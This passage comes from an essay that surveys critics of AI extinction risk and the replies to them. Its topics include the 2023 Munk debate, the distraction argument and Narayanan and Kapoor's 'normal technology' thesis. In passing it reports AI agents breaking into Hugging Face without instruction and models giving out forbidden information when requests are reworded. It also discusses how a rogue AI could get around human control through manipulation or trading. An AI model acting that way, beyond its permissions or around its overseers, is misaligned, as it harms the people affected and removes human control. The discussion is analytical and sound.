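Much of the September post is about the effects of talking about extinction. Marcus argues that a decade of this talk has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. Each time somebody says AI will kill everyone, he writes, venture capitalists put in billions more. He considers the resulting concentration of power highly dangerous in itself. He adds that people who fear extinction have raised perhaps a billion dollars without producing a working solution. Mitchell made the commercial point more simply in 2023, when she called it "great marketing" to say that your AI system could destroy humanity.

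Transformer's *Book Review*, which criticizes the Yudkowsky and Soares book, says that Peter Thiel's investment in DeepMind helped start the race that Yudkowsky had spent years warning against. It quotes Altman's remark that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". OpenAI and Anthropic both began with people who thought powerful AI was dangerous and wanted careful developers to build it first.

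Altman's remark was a taunt, however, and the link with investment is hard to establish. The pause letter appeared shortly after GPT-4, so investors that spring could have been responding to either one. Marcus lists the letter among the publicity successes of people who fear extinction, but he signed it himself, so if such warnings help the companies, he contributed.

The argument also has no bearing on whether the warnings are true, since a warning can raise a company's share price and still be true. But it can explain why a shared concern about concentrated power didn't bring Marcus closer to the people warning of extinction, whom he holds partly responsible for that concentration.

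### The Munk Debate

Mitchell and LeCun argued against the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" before a sold-out audience at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto on June 22, 2023, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped lead the campaign for a pause, argued for it.

Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they were open to changing their minds. Afterward, the figures were 64 and 36. LeCun and Mitchell therefore won by the usual rule for such events, that the side that gains support wins. But von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, writes that the voting system failed at the end and the organizers collected the second vote by email. Nobody knows how many people replied, so the shift could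 reflect who replied rather than a change of opinion.

Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but the vote totals show only the net shift. The result would have been the same if 13 percent had moved against the motion and 10 percent toward it. The vote still suggests that the debate between four leading researchers moved the balance of opinion very little.

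In an interview before the debate, Mitchell told the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths (2023), that AI could magnify disinformation in an already polarized society, magnify biases and perhaps disrupt economies, but she thought none of these was an existential threat. Asked which of her opponents' scenarios she found most credible, she said the bad-actor scenario was "the only plausible one". She rejected it too, doubting that AI would give people a new and uniquely powerful way to destroy humanity. She said complex societies are fragile but also resilient, and an attacker would have to get through many layers of institutions and technology.

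Griffiths also asked Mitchell about a slower danger that Tegmark had described to him earlier, in which companies and armies that let AI make their decisions outcompete those that don't, until people no longer run anything. Resilience is a weak answer to this, since the institutions would themselves be handing over the decisions. Mitchell instead replied that she saw no evidence that AI would become capable and autonomous enough in the near future to replace everything people do.

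Mitchell had good reason to doubt reports of AI autonomy at the time. The New York Times had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about why it needed help. Mitchell investigated and found that a person had suggested using a hired worker and had typed everything in. GPT-4 had no access to the web. The story exaggerated what AI could do in 2023, but companies have since built agents that browse the web, write and run code, and work unattended for long stretches.

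LeCun, Mitchell's partner in the debate, expected machines to reach human-level intelligence and to be safe. Since at least 2021, when Harris (2021) interviewed her in *Existential risk from AI*, Mitchell had been explaining why superhuman AI might not be close. Evidence of rapid progress should therefore weaken her position more than his.

### Understanding an instruction and caring about it

One of Mitchell's arguments doesn't depend on AI staying weak. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent system that is told by its owner to make paper clips and turns everything on Earth into them, including people. Mind Matters' *Santa Fe Prof Dissects End-of-World Super-AI Claims* (2022) describes her objection to such stories. By von Wendt's account of the debate, she held that a superintelligent AI would be smart enough to understand what people really want. On this view, a system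 able to outwit humanity would know that its owner didn't want people turned into paper clips.

A reader who commented on von Wendt's post wished that Bengio or Tegmark had given the standard reply, that the system would understand people's goals but not care about them. The same reply applies to Ng's claim that today's systems are already smart enough to know what people want. A salesman on commission doesn't become more honest by understanding his customers better, because the commission determines how he uses that understanding. Training may play a similar part in an AI system.

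The reply refutes the claim that intelligence by itself guarantees good behavior. It relies on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. But as another commenter pointed out, the thesis means only that a brilliant system with terrible goals is possible. It is no reason to think developers will produce one. If training usually makes systems act on what they understand people to want, Mitchell is right in practice, even though her critics are right that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good behavior.

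Mitchell's later work contains some evidence on this. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), she asks how a system trained extensively to refuse dangerous requests can so easily give out the forbidden information when a user words the request cleverly. Sometimes the system may fail to recognize the request as dangerous, which would be a failure of understanding. In other cases it may recognize the danger and answer anyway. Either way, developers could not rely on the system to refuse, despite its extensive training.

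### Jagged intelligence

Mitchell credits AI with much more in the essay than she did in Toronto. She mentions gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, help with long-standing problems in mathematics and biology, and better weather forecasts. Her subject is the unevenness of these abilities, which researchers call jaggedness. A person who can do advanced mathematics can also do simple arithmetic, so people expect the same of a machine, but it may get the arithmetic wrong.

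Researchers at Apple tested this by adding irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, because the small ones still count. Every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with these details. Those models are now old, and newer ones may well solve the kiwi problem, so the example is more useful for showing what kind of failure to look for than how common it is today.

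Some errors stay hidden because the answers look right. Mitchell writes that a network scored very well at sorting photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant, but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them. Other errors make misuse easier. Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding* describes how a few stickers on a stop sign made a computer read it as "Speed Limit 80". Unreliability and misuse are separate risks, but a person who wants to cause a crash could exploit a car that makes this mistake.

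Mitchell is less willing to treat AI systems as agents. In a May 2025 review of a book by the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, she wrote that it would be strange to say the Library of Congress "knows" more than any human alive. Some scholars would describe language models as similar to a library, a cultural technology through which people reach what others have written. In *Jagged Intelligence* she says that a language model has "no self-generated desires or motivations". She also explains how the choice of metaphor affects law. People who see AI as a tool will regulate its uses, as they do with medical devices, while those who see an agent that might go rogue will want to limit the computing power that companies can use for training.

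The library comparison fits a chatbot that answers questions better than it fits an agent, which can log in to a bank account or rewrite its own software. Whether an agent has self-generated desires may not matter much, since it has a goal as soon as someone gives it a task.

The journal gave the essay its subtitle, "The dangerous unknowns at the heart of LLMs". Mitchell had suggested a calmer title, "The Nature of AI's Intelligence" (Mitchell 2026, *On AI and "Jagged Intelligence"*).

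### When weak systems grow strong

In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results from an unreleased model. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system could be a legitimate step toward artificial general intelligence, or a clever use of synthetic data and Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, with "no generality whatsoever". He complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor how often the system failed. Those are proper scientific questions, and the failure rate matters most to his worry about reliability. But a few years ago critics could still doubt that AI had any skill at original mathematics, and the argument is now about whether that skill carries over to fields without an automatic checker.

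If AI is weak, that is a reason both to worry less about extinction and to avoid trusting AI too much. The first reason may weaken as AI improves, but the second can still hold because people trust better systems more. Suppose a program misreads one X-ray in 100, and doctors recheck all 1,000 that it reads each day, so they have ten mistakes to catch. An improved program misreads only one in 1,000, so hospitals let it read 100,000 a day with nobody checking. The improved program does more harm, because 100 patients a day get a wrong result.

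The clumsiness of AI systems was a sound reason not to fear a takeover by GPT-4, but that reason gets weaker with every improvement in planning, hacking and working alone. Uneven abilities aren't reassuring, because a system can be excellent at breaking into computers and poor at respecting the limits its operators set. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had roughly that combination. Their unreliability made them harder to predict but didn't stop them from acting.

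Marcus has partly allowed for this, because he expects superintelligence eventually and already accepts that nobody knows how to align it. His remaining disagreements with Yudkowsky and Soares are about how soon it will come and whether it would kill everyone. Mitchell's position is more vulnerable, because in Toronto she relied on AI having no autonomy or wishes of its own, and companies are now selling AI that acts autonomously.

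## Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and others: present harms and corporate power

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender agree with Marcus and Melanie Mitchell that AI systems are weaker than they look, but they focus mainly on the companies that sell them. In their view, AI harms people because businesses and governments choose to use it to police borders, put pressure on workers and copy artists' work. They think talk of extinction helps those companies avoid blame, so they are very reluctant to work with people who fear losing control of AI.

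### Who is responsible

Gebru, Bender and two colleagues answered the pause letter within three days. The letter had cited their best-known paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which describes a language model as a program that strings together likely sequences of words without understanding their meaning. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) criticized the letter for focusing on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressing none of the harms already happening. Companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, they wrote, while synthetic media spread prejudice and a few people gathered power. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of AI systems.

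They agreed with parts of the letter, including its call for watermarks on synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. They also agreed that unelected tech leaders should not make the big decisions about AI, but added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should not either. They asked for laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and model designs and hold them responsible for what their products generate.

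Their central claim is that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". Suppose a state agency buys a program that cuts a disabled man's home care from 40 hours a week to 20, and a caseworker tells him that the computer decided. That explanation hides the roles of the company that sold the program, the officials who chose it, and whoever set its rules.

That is a good reason to hold builders responsible, but doing so doesn't require believing that software only does what its builders choose. A man whose dog bites a neighbor may have to pay even though he never told it to bite. A company could be liable for its AI agents on the same basis.

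Bender came close to granting this in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast she hosts with Alex Hanna (Bender and Hanna, 2026). She described AI agents as text generators that someone has connected to other software "so that you can have random actions taken in the world". On that description, an agent can do things nobody intended. Bender would rightly blame whoever connected it, but knowing whom to blame doesn't ensure that anyone can stop the agent.

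The critics come from several fields. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, another author of the reply, are machine learning researchers. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Mitchell, now at Hugging Face, used to oversee ethical AI research at Google. Bender is a professor of linguistics who directs a master's program in computational linguistics, according to Bender and Hanna's *Beyond the Hype*. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* identifies the fourth author, Angelina McMillan-Major, as a linguist too. Hanna is a sociologist and DAIR's director of research, and Émile Torres, who writes with Gebru, is a philosopher. A linguist is well placed to say whether a program understands language, and a sociologist to say how employers use it. Neither has special authority on what AI will be able to do in ten years, and machine learning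 researchers disagree about that among themselves.

### The critique of general AI

Gebru and Torres ask why companies want to build artificial general intelligence. In their 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, they argue that engineers can properly test a system built for a specific job but not one that is supposed to do everything. They trace the ambition to build such systems to seven overlapping movements whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to use technology to enhance human beings, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future.

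Gebru and Torres say that these movements grew out of twentieth-century eugenics and that its racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the effort to build general AI. They also say that the language of "safety" helps companies evade accountability. Instead of general AI, they urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, with safety protocols suited to those tasks.

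The point about testing doesn't depend on the history. The maker of a car brake can test it because they know what load it must bear and what counts as failure, but the maker of a general system can't list everything people will ask of it. Someone who fears misalignment could accept this and reach the same conclusion, that nobody should build such a system yet.

The history is weaker evidence, because an idea with ugly origins can still be true. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative about the people it covers. The label can also make a change of mind look like a change of allegiance. When Yoshua Bengio wrote about rogue AI in May 2023, Gebru tweeted that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle, according to People of Color in Tech (2023). She pointed out that he had prominently cited Nick Bostrom, which is some evidence of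 his influences but doesn't show whether his argument is sound.

In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna treat the fear of an AI takeover as a product of corporate hype. According to KQED, they see AI's boosters and its "doomers" as two sides of the same coin, since both tell the public that AI is about to become immensely powerful. Religion News Service quotes the book's observation that nearly all doomers think AI development is a net good, and that many built their careers on it. Bender and Hanna allow that some people who sign warnings are sincere, but say others are running a con.

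A hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, objects that the book describes AI as it was in 2020 and that Bender and Hanna admit they don't use the technology. Their podcast gives this complaint some support. They played a clip of AI researcher David Krueger saying that leading companies use AI to write almost all their code, and Hanna called the claim "bullshit". Five months later, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code.

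Hanna had a stronger argument about tests. An Anthropic cofounder had pointed out that scores on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, rose from 2 percent in late 2023 to 93.9 percent for Mythos Preview. Hanna replied that a high test score doesn't necessarily mean a model will do well at ordinary work, and Bender added that the problems may have been in the training data. Both are standard scientific objections, but neither applies to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents got into a real company's computers.

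That autumn, after winning a Right Livelihood Award, often called the alternative Nobel, Gebru repeated her case against the companies. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei market faulty systems as all-knowing while lobbying to police themselves. She called the result regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to suit itself. In November, on a podcast described in Duran's *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), she discussed the environmental damage done by data centers, which she thinks nobody really needs.

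In Scientific American's *Timnit Gebru*, she praises one alternative, Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand organization that builds tools for reviving languages and runs them on its own computers instead of renting Google's or Amazon's. LeCun also wants communities to have AI in their own languages, but he would give them a powerful open model to adapt, while Gebru would rather they built something small for a purpose they chose.

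### The distraction argument

Gebru's circle is best known for the distraction argument, which has three premises:

1. Attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes a large share of them.
3. Present harms therefore get less than they otherwise would.

It also relies on the judgment that extinction is too unlikely to deserve that share. A fire drill takes time away from lessons, but people generally don't call it a distraction if they think the school could burn down. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent could accept all three premises and still want to discuss extinction more.

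The argument returned within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026, when Lennard (2026) wrote in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Noema, 2023), machine learning researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues give the best defense of the first premise. They point out that governments pass only so many laws a year and that academics can study only so many problems. People also take cues from each other about what matters, so public attention tends to concentrate on the same issues.

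The second premise is harder to support. On the podcast, Hanna and Bender complained that the Senate had given one of its nine AI Insight Forums entirely to existential risk, but that left eight for other subjects.

Hanna supported the third premise with the example of SB 1047, the California safety bill, saying the fight over it had blocked other policy on discrimination, labor protections and data transparency. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, draw the opposite lesson from California, because the governor vetoed that bill and signed several others on deepfakes and fake content. Those laws show that lawmakers could still deal with some present harms, but they don't rebut Hanna's point, since a law on deepfakes doesn't help a worker whom a program has unfairly rejected.

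Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers in Belgium, offer the most careful reconstruction of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In their version, such talk distracts because it increases hype and investment, lets tech executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for any of the four and conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs may exist. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, where they usually played risks down, as tobacco companies did. The Biden administration's executive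 order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement, and AI ethics organizations kept receiving money. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, and that is a reason to check the paper's examples, though it doesn't make them wrong.

Continued funding for work on present harms doesn't settle the question either. Suppose foundations spend $10 million a year on AI's risks, including $6 million on discrimination and similar harms. A few years later they spend $30 million, including $9 million on those harms. Groups working on them have 50 percent more money than before, but their share has fallen from 60 percent to 30 percent. Whether talk of extinction distracted the funders depends on where the additional $20 million would have gone without it, which budgets don't show.

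Present AI harms may not be the main concern competing with AI extinction risk for the public's attention. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked Americans who rejected the extinction statement why they did so. The most common reason, which 36 percent gave, was that other issues mattered more, often climate change, nuclear war or pandemics.

### Testing it on the public

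Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the most direct test of whether frightening headlines make people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments they carried out with 10,800 people between February and June 2024: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which stops researchers from searching the data for a result and then presenting it as the one they expected.

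They assigned participants to one group that read five headlines with short summaries about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another that read about immediate harms such as bias, a third that read about benefits, or a control group that read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

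| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction but did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. The only sign that they distracted people from immediate harms came in the second study, where participants rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower. That result narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Regardless of what they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

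The paper's title is a little stronger than this evidence supports. Hoes was more careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Participants saw five headlines once, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could rate both present and long-term risks highly without having to choose between them.

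People who give out funding, choose careers or write laws do face that trade-off. A committee chair with one free afternoon has to choose between a hearing on hiring software and one on superintelligence. A graduate who takes a well-paid fellowship in AI alignment won't spend those years auditing welfare algorithms. Both might rate present harms and extinction risk as equally serious in a survey, so an experiment on public concern can't show what they would give up. Finding that out would take records of what funders turned down, where students went and which bills never got a hearing, and a way to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

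### An offer from machine learning researchers

The Noema essay also proposed present concerns as common ground for both sides. Three of its four authors belong to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, and the fourth, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google. The four accept that extinction caused by a superintelligent AI is "not an impossibility" and that some research on it is worthwhile. They object to making extinction risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They would concentrate on surveillance, disinformation, military misuse and economic disruption, and argue that doing so would also make extinction less likely.

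They argue that a rogue AI would have to get past several points where people could stop it. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Until machines run the mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories, a superintelligent AI would have reason to keep people alive, much as people have reason to protect the plants that make oxygen. An AI might manipulate people into helping it, but society can prepare for that by fighting the scams and false information that AI produces now. Both sides can also agree to keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

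This gives people who fear loss of control something useful to do, but AI's dependence on people is less reassuring than it sounds. A dairy farmer depends on cows and takes good care of them, but the cows don't control the farm. Companies also have commercial reasons to automate mines and factories one at a time, so society could pass the checkpoints without deciding to. Swoboda and colleagues argue that a superintelligent system could get resources by trading on financial markets or manipulating people.

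Richards and colleagues also say that prioritizing extinction may impair work on known risks, while "the converse is not true". But if attention is finite, work on known risks must also take away from work on extinction, because time spent preventing phishing can't be spent on alignment. Their claim holds only if work on present harms prevents extinction about as well as direct work would, and they don't show that it does. Their example of a real conflict is more convincing. A ban on publishing powerful models might help keep a dangerous system under control, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

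### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on reasons

Two earlier proposals tried to avoid the quarrel over priorities. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that dividing the field into two camps was a mistake and that researchers should pay more attention to how the problems connect. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas went further in *Bridging the gap* (2021), borrowing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people who disagree about principles can still support the same measure, each for their own reasons.

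For example, a civil rights lawyer and an alignment researcher might both want a law that lets outsiders inspect powerful models, the lawyer to check whether a model marks down Black applicants and the researcher to check whether it behaves differently when it detects that it is being watched. They could draft the bill together without discussing extinction. The reply to the pause letter had already identified some measures of this kind, such as watermarks.

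Some conversation did follow. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) lists informal sessions that year at FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, and at a workshop run by Stuart Russell's research center, as well as a Stanford workshop on the social side of AI safety. AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit that works on present harms, later took a middle position in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), saying that it takes long-term risks seriously but rejects general AI as the sole focus.

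By 2026 people in Washington were discussing a version of Stix and Maas's idea. Nathalie Maréchal, a policy researcher at Northeastern University, told Bender and Hanna that people at progressive nonprofits wanted to "make common cause" with those who fear extinction, because the same policies would serve both. Maréchal said this was impossible because the extinction risk "is made up", and Hanna agreed completely.

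Maréchal's reason doesn't support her conclusion. A law against discriminatory software would protect job applicants even if half its supporters had backed it out of fear of a robot uprising. Her better objection is that progressives were treating effective altruists as friends because both opposed the technology industry's right wing, which she said didn't make effective altruists good allies. She thought progressives made this mistake more easily because effective altruists were funding fellowships, think tanks and congressional primary campaigns.

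Hanna and her hosts saw Bernie Sanders as an example of this. Maréchal had been impressed by the union leaders at an event Sanders held on AI and labor. A few weeks later, Sanders hosted a panel on "the existential threat of AI" with Max Tegmark, who celebrated a "Bernie to Bannon coalition" against superintelligence. Sanders still brought up jobs and data centers at the panel, so someone hoping for joint work could count him as a success. Hanna considered those remarks asides in an event about an imaginary danger.

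### Why agreement was hardest here

Gebru, Bender and their colleagues regard the safety movement as part of the corporate power they oppose. Gebru says Google fired her in December 2020 in a dispute over the Stochastic Parrots paper, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google fired Margaret Mitchell two months later. The pause letter, which later cited the paper, came from an institute whose largest listed donor in 2021 was the Musk Foundation, at about €3.5 million according to PC Gamer. Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Two months after her comment, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement.

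Given these views, Gebru is unlikely to accept the argument that if she fears a few companies controlling AI, she should also fear AI that nobody controls. She would probably see it as an excuse for those companies, because it shifts the concern from what they are doing now to what their product might do later.

The suspicion has some basis, but it can be used to dismiss any warning. Many signatories of the extinction statement had nothing to gain from AI companies, and even Maréchal saw that effective altruists and the industry's right wing were at odds. If critics treat a company's warning as marketing and an independent scientist's as a sign that he has joined an ideology, they can't count any expert's warning as evidence of danger.

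People on the safety side have made the distrust worse. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* reports that some called the critics' concerns dumb, and that others went to AI ethics conferences and asked researchers why they dismissed rogue AI, which left the researchers feeling interrogated. Some critics wanted safety researchers to acknowledge that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. Safety researchers could do that without giving up any of their beliefs about misalignment.

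## Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor: from misuse to loss-of-control incidents

Like Gebru and Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticize AI hype, but they have worked with people who fear an AI takeover and have publicly changed part of their position. Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University, where Kapoor is a doctoral student. In 2025 they worried mainly about what people would do with AI. In September 2026, two months after AI agents broke into a company's computers without being told to, the pair wrote that preventing such incidents was urgent and that they had made several mistakes. They still reject the idea that an agent outside its operators' control is bound to cause a catastrophe.

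### What AI can do and how far it has spread

Narayanan and Kapoor first set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute on April 15, 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, that doing so needs no drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and that AI will transform the economy over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea.

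In their main argument, Narayanan and Kapoor separate what AI can do from how widely people use it. Invention is developing a new method, such as the language model. Innovation is turning the method into products, and adoption is deciding to use one. Suppose a laboratory builds a model that reads blood tests better than any doctor. A software firm has to turn it into something a hospital ward can use, and regulators have to approve it. The hospital then has to test it on its own patients and change the nurses' routines, and a better model would shorten few of these steps.

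One of Narayanan and Kapoor's real examples, quoted in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, is a program from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Failures like this make hospitals cautious. They also pointed out that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that this use accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

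Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reduced their thesis to the causal claim that benefits and risks are "realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." On this view, people have many chances to shape the outcome and need not worry so much about how fast AI's abilities grow. The break-in damaged this part of their thesis most.

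### How they ordered the risks

The original essay covers accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment and slower "systemic" harms. Narayanan and Kapoor expected public anger and regulation to restrain careless companies. They compared AI accidents with nuclear accidents, which harmed people locally and provoked a backlash that held nuclear power back in many countries. They also thought the self-driving car company Cruise had fallen behind Waymo largely because it lost its license.

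In an arms race, companies or countries deploy AI with too little oversight because careful competitors lose. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this could happen in particular industries and that those industries' regulators should deal with it. They left out military AI, which is a large omission. The AI Futures Project objected that armies are central to any arms race and that the US military buys its most advanced AI from the same companies as everyone else.

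Narayanan and Kapoor gave the most weight to systemic harms, provided AI turns out to be a normal technology. Their list, which is close to Gebru's and Bender's, includes entrenched discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. Like LeCun, they thought that making powerful AI widely available would help prevent concentrated power.

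Narayanan and Kapoor took misuse seriously but wanted most defenses against it to be outside the AI model. A model often can't tell a harmful request from an innocent one, because the difference depends on things it doesn't know. For example, an email that asks an accounts clerk to open an invoice looks the same whether a supplier or a thief sends it. A model that refused to write such emails couldn't help honest businesses send invoices. They preferred mail filters that spot suspicious patterns, browsers that block malicious sites, and clerks who know what to look for.

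Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same argument about propaganda in an earlier AI as Normal Technology essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. They cited research that found true but misleading posts on social media had increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones. A propagandist could therefore ask a perfectly truthful model to summarize real news stories, then add the misleading context himself. They wrote that trying to build a model that nobody can misuse is like trying to make a computer "that can't be used for bad things."

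This argument is strong for requests that look ordinary, but weaker when the request itself reveals the danger, as a request for help making a pathogen more contagious might. Narayanan and Kapoor did not oppose training models to refuse, which they said could deter casual attackers, but they didn't want anyone to rely on it. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes their alternative as treating AI safety like cybersecurity, a continuous search for specific weaknesses with no final solution.

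### Why they called misalignment speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment "(by far) the most speculative" of the risks they discussed. They doubted that a company would let an AI system make important decisions before it had proved reliable in less critical work. A system that took commands too literally or lacked common sense would fail in that earlier work.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements settled the question. They consider nuclear war different because it depends on events that haven't happened yet, so no amount of observation now will settle whether it will occur. They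 consider misalignment speculative, like the asteroid, because research might show that the assumptions behind it don't hold for the AI that people are building.

They also argued that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too poorly grounded to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a precise model. The gap between Ng's estimate and the AI Impacts survey's median shows how widely such figures can vary.

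But a risk that may be zero can still be large enough to act on. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI built with current methods can never turn against people, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it can. The overall risk is then half of 10 percent, or 5 percent. If engineers told a town that its dam might have a fatal crack and that an inspection would settle it, the town would have good reason to inspect quickly and to keep people out of the valley until the inspection was done. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree about the inspection, because they made reducing uncertainty a main goal of AI policy, but they were much less willing to restrict AI in the meantime.

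### The reply from the authors of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. It published *AI 2027* in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. In that scenario, AI companies automate their own research and then make extremely rapid progress. The group responded to the essay in detail that summer.

It argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious users of AI, when the boldest would determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals might spend years considering a sepsis program, but one study had found that 76 percent of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a doctor who checks her plan with a chatbot still makes the decision. The AI Futures Project's better example was the AI companies themselves,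 which are lightly regulated, skilled at using AI, and largely free to put their latest models to work at once. If the danger arises inside those companies, slow adoption by hospitals offers little protection.

The group also rejected the category of speculative risk. Forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On one forecasting site, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16 to 40 percent. The group compared Narayanan and Kapoor with people who played down the coronavirus in early 2020 because a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions. The comparison favors the group, since other scares have come to nothing, but it is a fair warning against treating an uncertain danger as absent. The group noted that Narayanan and Kapoor's own worries were also speculative, because nobody knows whether AI will weaken or strengthen social trust.

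The most important disagreement was about whether people can control AI that they haven't aligned. The AI Futures Project considered outside controls invaluable while AI is roughly as capable as people, and accepted that they might work indefinitely if AI never becomes much more capable. It expected them to fail against superintelligence, just as a good password will stop an ordinary thief but not a determined intelligence agency. The CIA presumably has excellent computer security and still has to worry that some of its employees are Russian spies. The group argued that people will likewise need to know both whether a superintelligent system is on their side and how securely it is contained.

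Even so, the group called Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies" and noted that both sides wanted transparency rules, whistleblower protection, incident reports and international cooperation.

### Eleven points of agreement

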